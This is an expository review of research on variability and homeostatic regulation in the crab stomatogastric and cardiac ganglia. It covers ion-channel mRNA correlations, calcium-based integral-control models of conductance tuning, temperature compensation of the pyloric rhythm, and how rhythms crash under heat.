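In 2006 Marder's laboratory reported that three potassium currents in the LP neuron of *Cancer borealis* differed two- to fourfold between crabs, as did the messenger RNA for their channels. Crabs with more messenger RNA for the A-type channel had more A-type current, and the same was true of a calcium-activated potassium channel.

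Each crab has two PD neurons, so the laboratory could compare cells within an animal. PD neurons from different crabs varied significantly, but the two from the same crab had similar amounts of messenger RNA for the A-type channel and for the channel that carries the hyperpolarization-activated current (the H current). The laboratory suggested that electrically coupled neurons might share some of their regulation.

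Electrical coupling alone cannot explain why neurons in the same animal resemble each other. *Correlations in Ion Channel mRNA in Rhythmically Active Neurons* (Tobin, Cruz-Bermúdez and colleagues, 2009) examined the crab's cardiac ganglion, a group of nine neurons that drives the heart. Its five large motor neurons are electrically coupled and burst together, but motor neurons from the same ganglion were no more alike in their channel messenger RNA than motor neurons from different crabs. Across all the cells, the amount of messenger RNA varied three- to ninefold, depending on the gene.

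In 2007 Marder's laboratory found that, within a given type of STG neuron, cells with more messenger RNA for one channel often have proportionately more for certain others. Which channels are correlated depends on the type of neuron. In LP neurons, expression levels of the genes for the H current, the A-type current and two delayed-rectifier channels are all correlated with one another. In GM neurons, expression of the sodium channel gene is correlated with that of three potassium channel genes. Tobin and colleagues found correlations in 15 of the 28 pairs of genes they compared in the heart's motor neurons, and this set of correlations did not match that of any STG neuron type.

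Such pairings could help keep a neuron's activity stable. The H current makes LP rebound sooner after inhibition, and the A-type current delays the rebound, so a cell with more of both may start firing at about the usual time. This leaves open whether cells adjust their channels to achieve that stability or simply control the genes together. Either way, the correlations mean that real crabs lie along narrow bands in the space of possible conductances, rather than filling it as evenly as a grid does.

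However, messenger RNA levels do not always predict ionic currents. Viteri, Temporal and Schulz (2024), in *Distinct Strategies Regulate Correlated Ion Channel mRNAs and Ionic Currents*, distinguish neurons that are always active, like those of the pyloric circuit, from neurons that are active only in episodes. A relationship between mRNA and current established in PD or LP may not hold in a gastric mill neuron.

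### Synapses, currents and firing phase in the same crabs

Those measurements showed that crabs differ, but not whether the differences affect the rhythm. In 2009, Marder's laboratory and its collaborators investigated this by recording the rhythm and measuring several of its underlying parameters in the same animals.

They first recorded the rhythms of 69 crabs, with 137 cycles from each. The average period ranged from 0.53 to 1.44 seconds between crabs, but within each crab the period varied by only about 1.5 per cent from cycle to cycle. Bursts started and stopped at delays proportional to the period, so their phases did not depend on how fast a crab's rhythm ran. The most variable phase, the start of the PY burst, had a standard deviation of 0.05 of a cycle, or 45 milliseconds in a cycle of average length.

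For the synapses, the team clamped LP at a series of voltages while the rest of the circuit kept running. AB and PD inhibit LP at the same time, but their synapses have different reversal potentials, about −70 mV for AB and −90 mV for PD. The voltage at which the combined current reverses therefore reveals the mixture. If the combined conductance is $g_{total}$ and it reverses at $E$ millivolts, then

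$$g_{PD} = g_{total}\,\frac{-70 - E}{20}, \qquad g_{AB} = g_{total} - g_{PD}.$$

The combined conductance averaged 154 nanosiemens and its reversal potential averaged −77.5 mV, which gives about 58 nanosiemens for PD and 96 for AB. The reversal potential ranged from −85.2 to −72.7 mV across individual crabs, so the inhibition came mostly from PD in some crabs and mostly from AB in others.

The team also applied crustacean cardioactive peptide to LP to switch on the modulator-activated inward current, which proctolin also activates. The size of this current varied almost sixfold. The table gives each quantity's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean.

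| Quantity | Crabs | Mean | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyloric period | 69 | 0.90 s | 18.8% |
| AB synapse onto LP | 22 | 97 nS | 32.5% |
| PD synapse onto LP | 22 | 57 nS | 40.5% |
| AB and PD synapses combined | 22 | 154 nS | 18.9% |
| Modulator-activated current in LP | 15 | 3.19 nA | 38.6% |

The combined inhibition varied less than either part because crabs with a stronger PD synapse tended to have a weaker AB synapse (a correlation of −0.46). The standard deviation of the sum was 29 nanosiemens, compared with about 39 if the two had varied independently. The team suggested that crabs regulate the two synapses jointly. Some of the correlation could come from the method, though. An error of 2 mV in the reversal potential shifts about 15 nanosiemens of estimated conductance from one synapse to the other, so such errors alone would make the two estimates vary in opposite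 directions.

LP started firing at a later phase in crabs with a stronger PD synapse (correlation 0.77) and at a somewhat earlier phase in crabs with a stronger AB synapse (−0.45). This makes sense because PD's inhibition is slower and lasts longer. Eisen and Marder found in 1984 that changing the strength of the slow synapse shifts the phase of the neurons it inhibits. However, another laboratory found that in a species of spiny lobster, stronger inhibition from either PD or AB was associated with earlier LP firing.

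Unexpectedly, LP also started later in crabs with more of the modulator-activated current (a correlation of 0.75), although this current excites LP and should make it fire earlier. The team explained this as partial compensation. Crabs with a strong PD synapse also tended to have more of the current (a correlation of 0.56), so the extra excitation might cancel part of the delay that the synapse causes.

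The three correlations don't fit this explanation very well. If the current does make LP fire earlier, then among crabs with equally strong PD synapses, those with more of it should have earlier LP bursts. The usual formula for a partial correlation, which removes the influence of the synapse, gives

$$\frac{0.75 - 0.77 \times 0.56}{\sqrt{(1-0.77^2)(1-0.56^2)}} \approx 0.60,$$

so more of the current still goes with later firing. This is only a rough calculation, since the correlations come from samples of 15 and 22 crabs, and noise in the synaptic measurements would push the result upwards. Still, compensation remains a guess.

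In 11 crabs, LP's messenger RNA levels for the H and A-type channels correlated with the delay before its burst in seconds (0.77 and 0.68), but not significantly with its phase (0.32 and 0.23). In the PD neurons of eight crabs, the messenger RNA level for the A-type channel correlated with the period, at 0.82 or higher whichever PD neuron the team picked from each crab.

A correlation of 0.77 means that differences in the PD synapse statistically account for about 59 per cent of the variance in LP's starting phase ($0.77^2$). Some of the variation in parameters is therefore reflected in the rhythm, and different crabs' rhythms are similar but not identical. Researchers usually explain why a parameter can vary severalfold without harm by saying either that it has little effect on the rhythm or that other parameters compensate for it. Neither explanation is complete here, because either one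 alone would leave the parameter unrelated to the output.

### How far to trust the correlations

Later experiments give reason for caution about cause and effect. *Inter-Animal Variability in Activity Phase Is Constrained by Synaptic Dynamics* covers 28 preparations and describes both the strength of the inhibition LP receives and its shape over the cycle. Strength did not correlate with LP's phase. The researchers note that they measured strength differently, combining the inputs from AB and PD, whose effects on phase have opposite signs in the 2009 data. That would weaken the correlation but probably not erase it, because with the 2009 figures, the combined current at their holding voltage should still correlate with phase at roughly 0.5.

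Several features of the inhibition's *shape* did correlate with phase, so the researchers tested whether they affected it. They blocked most of LP's synaptic input and used a dynamic clamp to inject 80 artificial versions of the inhibition into the LP neurons of ten crabs. The combination of features that varied most between crabs correlated with phase, but changing it had little effect on when LP fired. The largest effect came from a combination that hardly varied between crabs, roughly the fraction of the cycle during which LP is inhibited. A parameter can therefore strongly affect the output without correlating with it across crabs, because it is nearly the same in all of them.

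Small samples add to the uncertainty. The correlation of 0.75, from 15 crabs, has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.39 to 0.91. The correlation of 0.32 between LP's H-channel messenger RNA and its phase, from 11 crabs, has an interval of about −0.35 to 0.77, so its lack of significance is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated. The 2009 team also tested many pairs of quantities at the usual 5 per cent threshold, which makes a few false positives likely. The PD synapse's correlation with phase is one of the safer results, because a single test would produce a correlation that strong by chance less than one time in a thousand.

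Measurement error could make identical crabs look different, but it probably doesn't explain most of the variation. Random error would not make the two PD neurons of one crab resemble each other, nor would it make currents agree with messenger RNA counts. False correlations between genes are a more serious risk, because the conversion of RNA to DNA works better in some samples than in others, which raises or lowers every count together. Tobin and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each count by the amount of a ribosomal RNA in the same cell. In another laboratory, Schneider, Itani and colleagues (2022) also found substantial variation in LP's potassium currents, H current and PD synapse, and the modulator-activated current varied by a similar proportion (*Neuromodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Neuronal Output*).

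The crabs in all these experiments were wild animals bought from suppliers, with different genes, ages and histories, so Günay and colleagues find it unsurprising that their neurons differ. Season may matter too. The heart neurons that Tobin and colleagues collected in August had five times as much messenger RNA for the H channel as those they collected in November. Dissection can also add variation, since the 2009 preparations differed in how many of the nerves carrying modulatory input remained intact. Neurons of the same type also vary severalfold in genetically identical mice, so genetic differences are not the whole explanation. Wild crabs have an advantage for this question because they had survived for years by finding their own food, which means their circuits worked well enough to keep them alive.

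### How similar two rhythms must be

"Good enough" is hard to quantify. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) based their standard on the variation among real lobsters. This is reasonable, but it makes their definition of sameness depend on how much the animals already differ. If the lobsters had varied more, more circuits would have met the standard.

*Inter-Animal Variability in Activity Phase Is Constrained by Synaptic Dynamics* argues that variability can be judged large or small only against a reference. One reference is the variation from cycle to cycle within a single crab. Phases varied about as much within one crab as they did between crabs, while the period varied much more between crabs than within one. Variability between crabs could also be compared with the change that a neuromodulator produces. Phases in untreated crabs mostly stay within a range that differs from the ranges seen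 under various modulators.

Other researchers think the field has exaggerated how constant the output is. *Output variability across animals and levels in a motor system* (2018), a study of the leech heartbeat, lists walking in mice, swimming in zebrafish and chewing in crabs among the behaviours that differ noticeably between individuals. The paper adds that a phase can be independent of the period and still vary considerably between animals. It concludes that each leech arrives at its own solution for a working heartbeat, and the patterns that produce the heartbeat differ measurably between leeches.

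How much variation a tolerance permits also depends on the direction of the change. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) analyses a three-cell pyloric model with 20 adjustable channel numbers and scores it by how close its period or duty cycles come to target values. Near the best setting, the loss of performance is approximately

$$L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i\,\delta_i^2,$$

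where each $\delta_i$ is the distance moved along one particular combination of parameters and $\lambda_i$ measures how sensitive the rhythm is to that combination. If the animal can accept a loss of up to $\varepsilon$, it can move as far as $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\lambda_i}$ in that direction alone. Accepting four times the loss doubles every range. A combination with a sensitivity 10,000 times lower can vary 100 times as far.

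In the model, the sensitivities spread almost evenly over many orders of magnitude, so no gap separates the parameters that matter from those that don't. The dividing line depends on the tolerance, which reflects how strictly the researcher defines a working rhythm.

The critics' own later work illustrates that some parameters of a cell can be tightly regulated while others vary widely. In *Probing the Dynamics of Identified Neurons with a Data-Driven Modeling Approach* (2008), Nowotny, Levi and Selverston fitted a model to recordings of LP neurons and tested how far its parameters could change. The model was much more robust to these changes when it had to preserve only the trends in the neuron's responses. Even then, the most restricted parameters could move by only about 17 per cent up or down, while the least restricted could fall to a tenth of their values or rise tenfold.

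### A cost of variability in the heart

Variation that doesn't affect the normal rhythm can still make a circuit vulnerable. The crab's heart contracts properly only if the five large motor neurons of the cardiac ganglion fire together. These neurons receive common input from pacemaker cells and normally produce almost identical bursts, although their conductances differ. Ransdell, Nair and Schulz (2013), in *Neurons within the Same Network Independently Achieve Conserved Output*, proposed that each cell reaches this output through its own balance of conductances.

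A drug that blocks some potassium channels upsets those balances unequally. In *Synergistic plasticity of intrinsic conductance and electrical coupling restores synchrony*, Lane, Samarth and colleagues (2016) applied tetraethylammonium to three of the five cells, at a dose that removes about 92 per cent of the targeted potassium current in isolated cells. The neurons fired more spikes and their voltages matched less closely. In one pair, the squared correlation between the voltage traces fell from 0.98 to 0.73. Synchrony returned within an hour with the drug still present, partly because the electrical coupling between the cells increased. Most measures of how strongly the cells fired improved but did not fully return to normal.

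This problem arises from differences among cells in the *same* animal, so it does not imply that a crab is worse off because its LP neuron differs from another crab's. The PD neurons also need to burst together, and having similar conductances within each crab may reduce the risk of this problem, though nobody has shown that this is why their conductances are similar.

### What remains of the objection

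The measurements address the critics' central doubt by showing that the channels and synapses of the same identified neuron do differ severalfold between healthy crabs. A single narrow set of values for the whole species no longer plausibly describes the parameters that researchers have measured.

The measurements support the simulations less strongly than this suggests, because the experimenters measured only a few parameters in each crab. To find two real crabs that differ as widely as some of the survey's matching circuits, they would have to measure every channel and synapse in both. The correlations also make some pairs in the database unlikely in nature, since a crab with a lot of one channel tends to have more of the channels correlated with it. Szűcs and Selverston's case for tight regulation also still holds in a narrower form, because the fraction of each cycle during which LP is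 inhibited varies little and has a large effect on when LP fires.

The measurements also cannot show whether the differences between crabs are necessary, because one crab's LP conductances might work well in another crab's circuit. Günay and colleagues raise the idea of transplanting a neuron into a different animal to see whether it reproduces that animal's rhythm, and note that a computer simulation is the closest available substitute. Such exchanges worked in their leech model, where all six animals could share one set of intrinsic conductances.

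## Models of how neurons tune their own conductances

Each crab must maintain its own working set of conductances, even though its neurons replace their ion channels over hours, days or weeks and the animal may live for years. Feedback is the main alternative to a genome that specifies a fixed value for each conductance. In *activity-dependent regulation*, a neuron makes more or fewer channels according to how active it has recently been. Fixed values would not explain why the same neuron's conductances differ severalfold between crabs, and they would be wrong as soon as the cell grew.

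Experiments in the 1990s showed that single STG neurons can do something like this. Gina Turrigiano and colleagues removed neurons from the ganglion and kept them alone in a dish. At first the cells fired only when stimulated, producing steady spikes. Three days later, the same stimulation produced bursts, although no other neurons were driving the cells.

### Calcium as a measure of activity

Calcium flows into a neuron through voltage-dependent channels whenever the cell is active, so its average calcium level follows recent activity. Calcium also influences the proteins that switch genes on and off. In 1993 Gwendal LeMasson, Marder and Larry Abbott built a model neuron that adjusted its conductances according to its calcium level. Some early models reached the same conductances from any starting point, whereas conductances in real crabs vary from animal to animal. A later model with three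 calcium sensors produced such varied conductances that some of its neurons were unstable.

O’Leary, Williams and colleagues, in *Cell types, network homeostasis and pathological compensation* (2014), derived a rule from the steps by which any cell makes a protein. The gene for channel type $i$ produces messenger RNA, in amount $m_i$, and the messenger RNA produces channels, which give the maximal conductance $g_i$:

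$$\tau_i\,\frac{dm_i}{dt} = [\mathrm{Ca}]_{target} - [\mathrm{Ca}], \qquad \tau_g\,\frac{dg_i}{dt} = m_i - g_i$$

The right side of the first equation is the error, the gap between the target calcium level and the actual one. Messenger RNA for every channel type increases while calcium is below target and decreases while it is above, and a smaller time constant $\tau_i$ makes these changes faster. In the second equation, each conductance follows its messenger RNA with a delay. The messenger RNA levels and conductances stop changing only when average calcium equals the target. Engineers call this integral control, because the correction depends on the running total of past errors.

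Two reaction rates can set the calcium target, so the cell does not need to store it separately. Suppose the cell produces a regulatory molecule at a rate $k[\mathrm{Ca}]$ and breaks it down at a constant rate $r$, because the enzymes responsible are already working at full capacity. The amount of the molecule then holds steady only when the calcium level is $r/k$, so that level is the target.

The same calculation suggests that one such molecule has to control all the channels. O'Leary and colleagues simulated a cell in which an inward and an outward conductance had separate regulators with slightly different calcium targets. The calcium level could never match both targets at once, so the error kept accumulating and both conductances grew without limit.

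### Why the conductances keep fixed ratios

Integrating the first equation over time gives

$$m_i(t) = m_i(0) + \frac{X}{\tau_i}, \qquad X = \int_0^t \left([\mathrm{Ca}]_{target} - [\mathrm{Ca}]\right)dt'.$$

The accumulated error $X$ is the same for every channel, because they all respond to the same calcium level. Once the cell settles, $g_i = m_i$. If the starting amounts were small, $g_i \approx X/\tau_i$, and dividing one conductance by another cancels $X$:

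$$\frac{g_i}{g_j} \approx \frac{\tau_j}{\tau_i}.$$

For example, Gorur-Shandilya, Marder and O'Leary (2020), in *Activity-dependent compensation of cell size is vulnerable to targeted deletion*, use a model neuron with a sodium conductance of 1,370 microsiemens per square millimetre and an A-type potassium conductance of 379. They set each time constant to 5,000 divided by the conductance, which gives 3.65 for sodium and 13.19 for the A-type channel. The rule should therefore produce a sodium to A-type ratio of 13.19/3.65, or about 3.6. The table applies the rule to three cells with invented starting amounts and accumulated errors.

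| Cell | Sodium at start | A-type at start | Accumulated error | Sodium at end | A-type at end | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 5,000 | 1,375 | 389 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 2,500 | 695 | 195 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 2,370 | 2,379 | 1.0 |

Cells 1 and 2 began with opposite imbalances and finished with nearly the same ratio, although one has twice as much of both channels as the other. On a graph of sodium against A-type conductance, many such cells would form a straight line through the origin, and an experimenter would report a strong correlation. This result depends on the cells starting with few channels. Cell 3 began with so much of both that growth could not erase the original proportions.

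Cells of one type stop at different points along the line if they need different amounts of conductance to reach the calcium target. In the 2014 simulations, these needs differed mainly because of the leak, a constant background conductance that the rule did not control and that varied a hundredfold between cells. Twenty model neurons with random starting values ended with conductances that differed severalfold, but all burst in a similar way. With other sets of time constants, the same seven channel types produced steadily firing cells, or cells that burst in response to injected current of either sign.

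The rule produces only some of the parameter sets that work. In *Correlations in ion channel expression emerge from homeostatic tuning rules* (2013), O'Leary, Williams and colleagues used the older model with three calcium sensors to compare two ways of finding bursting neurons. They let 9,370 model cells regulate themselves from random starts, and 8,087 reached their targets. They also generated two million cells at random, without regulation, and kept the 8,638 whose calcium signals came within 10 per cent of the same targets. Both groups included the same kinds of bursting. The self-regulated cells had clear correlations among their conductances, most of which were weak or absent in the random group. Correlations between channels in real neurons may therefore be a by-product of how the cells grew, and a cell with other proportions might burst just as well.

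To regulate seven conductances, the genome must still specify seven time constants and a calcium target, one number more than if it specified the conductances directly. But the cell can then correct for growth, channel turnover and an unpredictable leak. The specified numbers may not have to be exact. When the speed and even the direction of each channel's regulation were chosen at random in the 2013 paper's simple three-conductance model, 62 per cent of the choices still brought calcium stably to its target. Reaching that target does not guarantee any particular pattern of firing, though.

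### How well the rule fits real neurons

The 2014 model predicts that the slope of the line relating two channels' messenger RNA levels equals the ratio of their production rates. Nobody had measured those rates in single neurons when the paper appeared, so the match between the model's straight lines and the measured correlations is suggestive but not a test.

Experiments that change the neurons' activity provide better evidence. According to the review *Homeostatic regulation of neuronal function* (2023), most correlations between channel messenger RNAs in STG neurons returned when experimenters removed the cells' inputs and then artificially imposed normal activity. This is hard to explain if the genes simply share a fixed genetic control.

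Other findings suggest that activity is only part of the explanation. When researchers made pyloric neurons produce extra A-type channels, the cells' H current also increased, a response they described as independent of activity. *Ionic current correlations are ubiquitous across phyla* (2019) mentions unpublished observations that correlations between currents disappear about two hours after the loss of neuromodulators. That is fast for a process thought to work through gene expression over many hours or days.

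The model also predicts that all conductances rise or fall together, but mature neurons are known to raise some while lowering others. O'Leary and colleagues suggest that cells change the rule that regulates their conductances after they mature. They tested this on a model pacemaker with a burst period of 123 milliseconds. After they added an extra leak, the original rule restored the calcium level but left the period at 181 milliseconds. They then tried 38,400 other sets of time constants and found one that kept the period at 129 milliseconds, with three of the seven channels regulated in the opposite direction. The search shows that a better rule exists for that disturbance, but it doesn't explain how a neuron would acquire it.

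### Deleting a channel

The rule can only scale conductances up or down along one direction, set by the time constants. Growth requires this kind of scaling because a larger membrane dilutes every channel by the same factor, so restoring the density means adding channels in their existing proportions. Gorur-Shandilya and colleagues tested this idea on 635 model neurons with similar bursts. At about 80 per cent of the points where regulation could settle after a change of size, the burst period and duty cycle were within 20 per cent of their original values.

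Deleting one channel type changes the proportions, and no amount of scaling can bring them back. The remaining channels increase or decrease together until calcium is on target again, whatever the cell is then doing. O’Leary and colleagues deleted channels from two kinds of model neuron:

| Model neuron | Deleted channel | Immediate effect | After regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursting | H current | Silence | Bursts return |
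| Bursting | Slow calcium | Faster bursts in one cell, silence in another | Bursts return in both |
| Bursting | Transient calcium | Silence | Steady firing, no bursts |
| Steadily firing | Slow calcium | Slightly altered rate | Rate restored |
| Steadily firing | Transient calcium | Faster firing | Silence |

Calcium returned to its target in all of these cases. In the third case, the cell became active again but in the wrong way. In the last, the deletion alone did little harm, but regulation then silenced the cell.

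A silent neuron can have the same average calcium level as an active one. Gorur-Shandilya and colleagues traced this to voltages at which some calcium channels stay partly open. If a cell comes to rest at such a voltage, calcium enters steadily, the average matches the target, and the error is zero. They calculated that a cell can get stuck in this way only if its calcium channel density is above a critical value.

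Some changes in conductance had no immediate effect on the model's bursting but led to failure once regulation had responded. An experimenter who deletes a channel and records at once could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who records weeks later.

### A feedback loop that preserves a ratio

Real neurons can also rebalance two conductances within minutes. Krenz, Hooper and colleagues (2013), in *Activation of high and low affinity dopamine receptors generates a closed loop*, studied the LP neuron of the spiny lobster, in which the A-type current delays the rebound from inhibition and the H current speeds it up. Dopamine, one of the ganglion's neuromodulators, weakens the A-type current, and LP starts firing about 20 per cent earlier in the cycle. Dopamine also shortens LP's bursts by about 30 per cent and makes the rhythm about 10 per cent faster. Over the next hour, with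 dopamine still present, LP goes back to firing at its normal point in the cycle, but its bursts stay short and the rhythm stays fast.

To find out why, Krenz and colleagues blocked the neuron's own activity with a toxin, then used a voltage clamp either to impose LP's usual slow waves or to hold the voltage constant. Without dopamine, the H current did not change significantly in either case. Dopamine made the H current sensitive to activity, so that it fell in cells that received the waves and rose in cells held at a constant voltage.

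They then imposed the shorter and more frequent waves that dopamine normally causes. Within ten minutes the A-type current fell to 81 per cent of its original size and the H current to 87 per cent, so the ratio between them changed by about 7 per cent, which was not statistically significant. To test whether the drop in H current mattered, they used a dynamic clamp to replace the missing current in five working preparations, and LP's phase failed to recover.

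The explanation is still incomplete, because the ratio recovered in ten minutes but the phase took up to an hour. Krenz and colleagues suspected that spikes, which their artificial waves lacked, would slow the ratio's recovery, so they added them. With realistically timed spikes, the H current did fall more slowly, but even after two hours it had not fallen enough to make up for the loss of A-type current, which was now larger. They attribute that larger loss to the unnaturally big spikes they had to apply at the cell body. That may be right, but the ratio recovered only under the less realistic stimulation.

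The loop also allows another interpretation of Szűcs and Selverston's channel-blocking experiments. Krenz and colleagues point out that the lobsters' ganglia still had their modulatory inputs, so fast compensation could have hidden differences in conductances between animals.

### From single neurons to the circuit

The calcium level in an LP neuron does not directly indicate whether PY fires before or after it. Even so, O'Leary and colleagues built a three-cell model of the pyloric circuit in which each cell regulated its own channels and the synapses, and 99.6 per cent of 507 runs from random starts produced the three-phase rhythm. When they added a leak that silenced the pacemaker, 93.5 per cent of the circuits recovered. However, they had adjusted the time constants by hand and then searched for sets that worked reliably. The result therefore shows that suitable settings exist for one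 circuit, but not whether they exist for others.

Stolting and Beer took up that question in *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (May 2026). They used simpler model neurons, each with an output between 0 and 1 that counts as a burst when it is above 0.5. A circuit of three such neurons has 15 parameters: three time constants, nine connection strengths and three biases, which set how easily each neuron becomes active. An evolutionary search produced 100 circuits with the pyloric firing order and timing close to that of real lobsters.

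Seven of the 15 parameters spanned more than 94 per cent of their allowed range across the 100 circuits. This is more evidence of degeneracy in a very different kind of model, though each parameter's range depends only on the circuits with its highest and lowest values. Stolting and Beer considered 100 circuits too few to describe how the parameters vary together.

The researchers then let the LP and PD neurons regulate their own biases. Each neuron raised its bias when its average output fell below a target range and lowered it when the output rose above the range. For every circuit, they evolved five regulators with different targets and speeds, and tested whether each regulator restored the rhythm after the two biases were set to various wrong values. In 71 circuits, at least one regulator succeeded from all 36 starting points. In 26, the best regulators succeeded from only some starting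 points, and in three, none succeeded.

Success depended on whether neurons with the right average activity would also fire in the right order. Suppose that LP's target average is 0.3 and PD's is 0.4. Many circuits whose neurons fire in the wrong order could have those averages, but the regulators change only two biases, so they can reach only a limited set of circuits. If every circuit in that set with the target averages is pyloric, regulation can stop only at a working rhythm. If some are not, it may stop at one of those, depending on where it started. The target must also be stable. In one circuit, raising LP's bias *lowered* LP's average output because of how the other neurons responded, so each correction made the error worse.

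When Stolting and Beer mapped the averages, they found that 80 of the 100 circuits had targets that only pyloric circuits met. In 14, every pair of averages that occurred in a pyloric circuit also occurred in a non-pyloric one, so no target could select only pyloric circuits. The map explained why narrow target ranges worked best, since a wide range lets regulation stop at more circuits that don't oscillate. But it did not predict every outcome, as some circuits never settled and their biases cycled slowly without reaching the target.

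A species cannot evolve a separate regulator for each animal, so it matters whether different circuits can share one. Of the 3,160 possible pairs among the 80 circuits, 96.7 per cent had at least one regulator that worked for both. In a second collection of circuits, which fired in the right order but with more varied timing, 69.2 per cent of pairs had one. These results do not show that one regulator would work for all the circuits, but they make it more plausible that diverse animals share a common rule.

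Regulation worked considerably better when PY could also adjust its bias. With three regulated neurons, 99 of the 100 circuits had a regulator that restored the rhythm after all 27 disturbances tested. The third average often distinguished working circuits from faulty ones when the first two did not. All these disturbances changed only the biases that the neurons could adjust, so the percentages do not measure how often regulation would succeed after damage to a synapse or another part it could not adjust.

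## Perturbation experiments on circuits that normally behave alike

Feedback from activity can correct only errors that alter activity. If two crabs have different conductances but the same rhythm, this feedback does not correct the difference, which can last as long as conditions stay the same. To find such hidden differences, physiologists disturb the circuit in each animal and check whether the rhythms still match.

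To separate two circuits that normally behave alike, a disturbance must act unequally on whatever differs between them and push at least one of them out of its working range. Suppose a neuron bursts normally when its calcium and H conductances add up to 100. Cell A has a calcium conductance of 80 and an H conductance of 20, and cell B has the reverse. A drug that halves the calcium conductance lowers A's total to 60 but B's only to 90, so A may stop bursting while B continues. A drug that halves both conductances lowers each total to 50, and the cells still look alike.

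Temperature is a good perturbation to test because it changes every channel and synapse at once, by different amounts. Crabs also face it in the sea, since their bodies are as warm as the water around them. In shallow water in summer, *Cancer borealis* can experience anything from 8 to 24°C in a single day.

### Steady phases in a warming ganglion

Biologists describe sensitivity to temperature with a number called $Q_{10}$, the factor by which a process speeds up or grows when the temperature rises by 10°C:

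$$r(T) = r(T_0)\,Q_{10}^{(T-T_0)/10}$$

A process with a $Q_{10}$ of 1 does not change with temperature. In *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern*, Tang, Goeritz and colleagues (2010) warmed seven preparations from 7 to 23°C. The pyloric rhythm sped up about fourfold, from 0.7 to 2.9 cycles per second, but the neurons still started and stopped firing at almost the same phases of the cycle. The team also measured some of the currents that determine when LP fires. The last column below gives the formula's result for a rise of 16°C.

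| Quantity | $Q_{10}$ | Change over 16°C |
|---|---|---|
| Pyloric frequency | 2.32 | 3.8-fold |
| Phase at which LP starts | 1.00 | None |
| Inhibitory current into LP | 2.29 | 3.8-fold |
| A-type conductance | 1.90 | 2.8-fold |
| Rate at which A-type channels inactivate | 3.78 | 8.4-fold |
| H conductance | 3.13 | 6.2-fold |

As temperature rises, LP's phase stays the same even though the currents behind it change by very different factors. This is partly because the A-type and H currents have opposite effects on LP's rebound, so the effects of their increases partly cancel. In a large family of model LP neurons, the burst typically started at a later phase as the rhythm sped up. Giving the A-type and H currents their measured temperature sensitivities reduced this drift.

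Not all model neurons show such stability. Tang and colleagues also took 1,270 model neurons that all burst at 23.5°C and gave the gating of every current a $Q_{10}$ of 2, so that the models differed only in their maximal conductances. Between 7 and 23.5°C, 60.5 per cent kept bursting and sped up steadily with warmth, and 41 per cent of all the models also kept a roughly constant duty cycle. Others slowed down when warmed or switched between bursting and steady firing.

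All seven real ganglia passed a test that many of the models failed. Prinz and her co-authors had suspected that requiring good behaviour under more than one condition would eliminate many of their simulated circuits. These results are consistent with this, although the models here were single neurons. Circuits that meet such a requirement can still differ from one another. For *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, Alonso and Marder took 36 model pyloric circuits with different conductances and searched for $Q_{10}$ values that would let each one keep its three-phase rhythm as it warmed. They found circuits that could do this.

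### Crashes

Above a certain temperature the pyloric rhythm breaks down, or "crashes". Marder's laboratory described these failures in *Robustness of a rhythmic circuit to short- and long-term temperature changes* (2012). The main finding, summarized in a later review by Marder, Haddad and colleagues, *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* (2015), is that preparations respond similarly over the range they tolerate, then crash in different ways. In one preparation at 31°C, the PD neurons stopped firing, LP almost stopped and PY fired steadily. The normal rhythm returned when the ganglion cooled to 11°C.

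Individual parts of the circuit also fail in different ways. In *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, researchers used drugs to isolate the pacemaker neurons and warmed them to 31°C. Up to about 23°C, the pacemaker's frequency changed with temperature just as the whole circuit's did. Above that, some pacemakers sped up, some slowed down and many stopped, apparently in two distinct ways. Marder and colleagues report a similar pattern in 15 isolated LP neurons. Most fired faster as they warmed from 11 to 23°C, but many slowed or stopped with further heating.

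The same thing happens in other species. *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness* (Stein, Torres and colleagues, 2023) reports tests on two shore crab species whose pyloric rhythms tolerate a temperature range of more than 30°C. In *Hemigrapsus sanguineus*, the neurons' behaviour at high temperatures varied substantially between animals. Near 0°C the rhythm failed more uniformly. LP typically dropped out of the rhythm first, while PD and PY kept alternating.

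The temperatures a crab has recently lived in affect how warm its ganglion can get before its rhythm crashes. When Marder's laboratory kept crabs in warm water for three to four weeks, their ganglia behaved much as before at ordinary temperatures, but their crash temperatures rose. A similar experiment occurred naturally in the winter of 2011–2012, when the sea where the laboratory's crabs lived was 6 to 8°C warmer than usual. Four preparations from these animals kept going until 36 or 37°C, well above what the laboratory had seen before, and crash temperatures fell again in the next two years. Recordings at 11°C would not have revealed this change in the circuits.

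The variety of crashes fits with crabs having different conductances, but it is weaker evidence than the measurements of the conductances themselves. A circuit close to failure can be very sensitive to small fluctuations, so the same ganglion might crash differently each time. Since crashes are reversible, an experimenter can heat each ganglion several times and check whether its crashes are more like each other than like those of other ganglia.

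### A map of normal and failing rhythms

Crashes are difficult to compare using the usual measures because a neuron that fires at random, for example, has no burst period or phase. Gorur-Shandilya, Cronin and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, therefore used the times of individual spikes. They divided ten years of recordings from 426 crabs into 94,844 segments of 20 seconds each. They summarized each segment as a fixed-length list of numbers describing the intervals between spikes within PD and within LP, and the timing of each neuron's spikes relative to the other's. The t-SNE algorithm then placed similar segments close together on a two-dimensional map, and the researchers inspected samples from each cluster and labelled it by hand.

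They labelled 57 per cent of the pieces regular, meaning PD and LP alternated in bursts of at least two spikes. The other 11 labels cover states such as irregular bursting, PD bursting while LP is silent, and complete silence. The 57 per cent reflects this mix of experiments, many of which were designed to disrupt the rhythm. It also excludes PY, whose spikes are hard to identify when the rhythm is irregular. t-SNE can create false clusters, but a different mapping algorithm arranged the data in much the same way.

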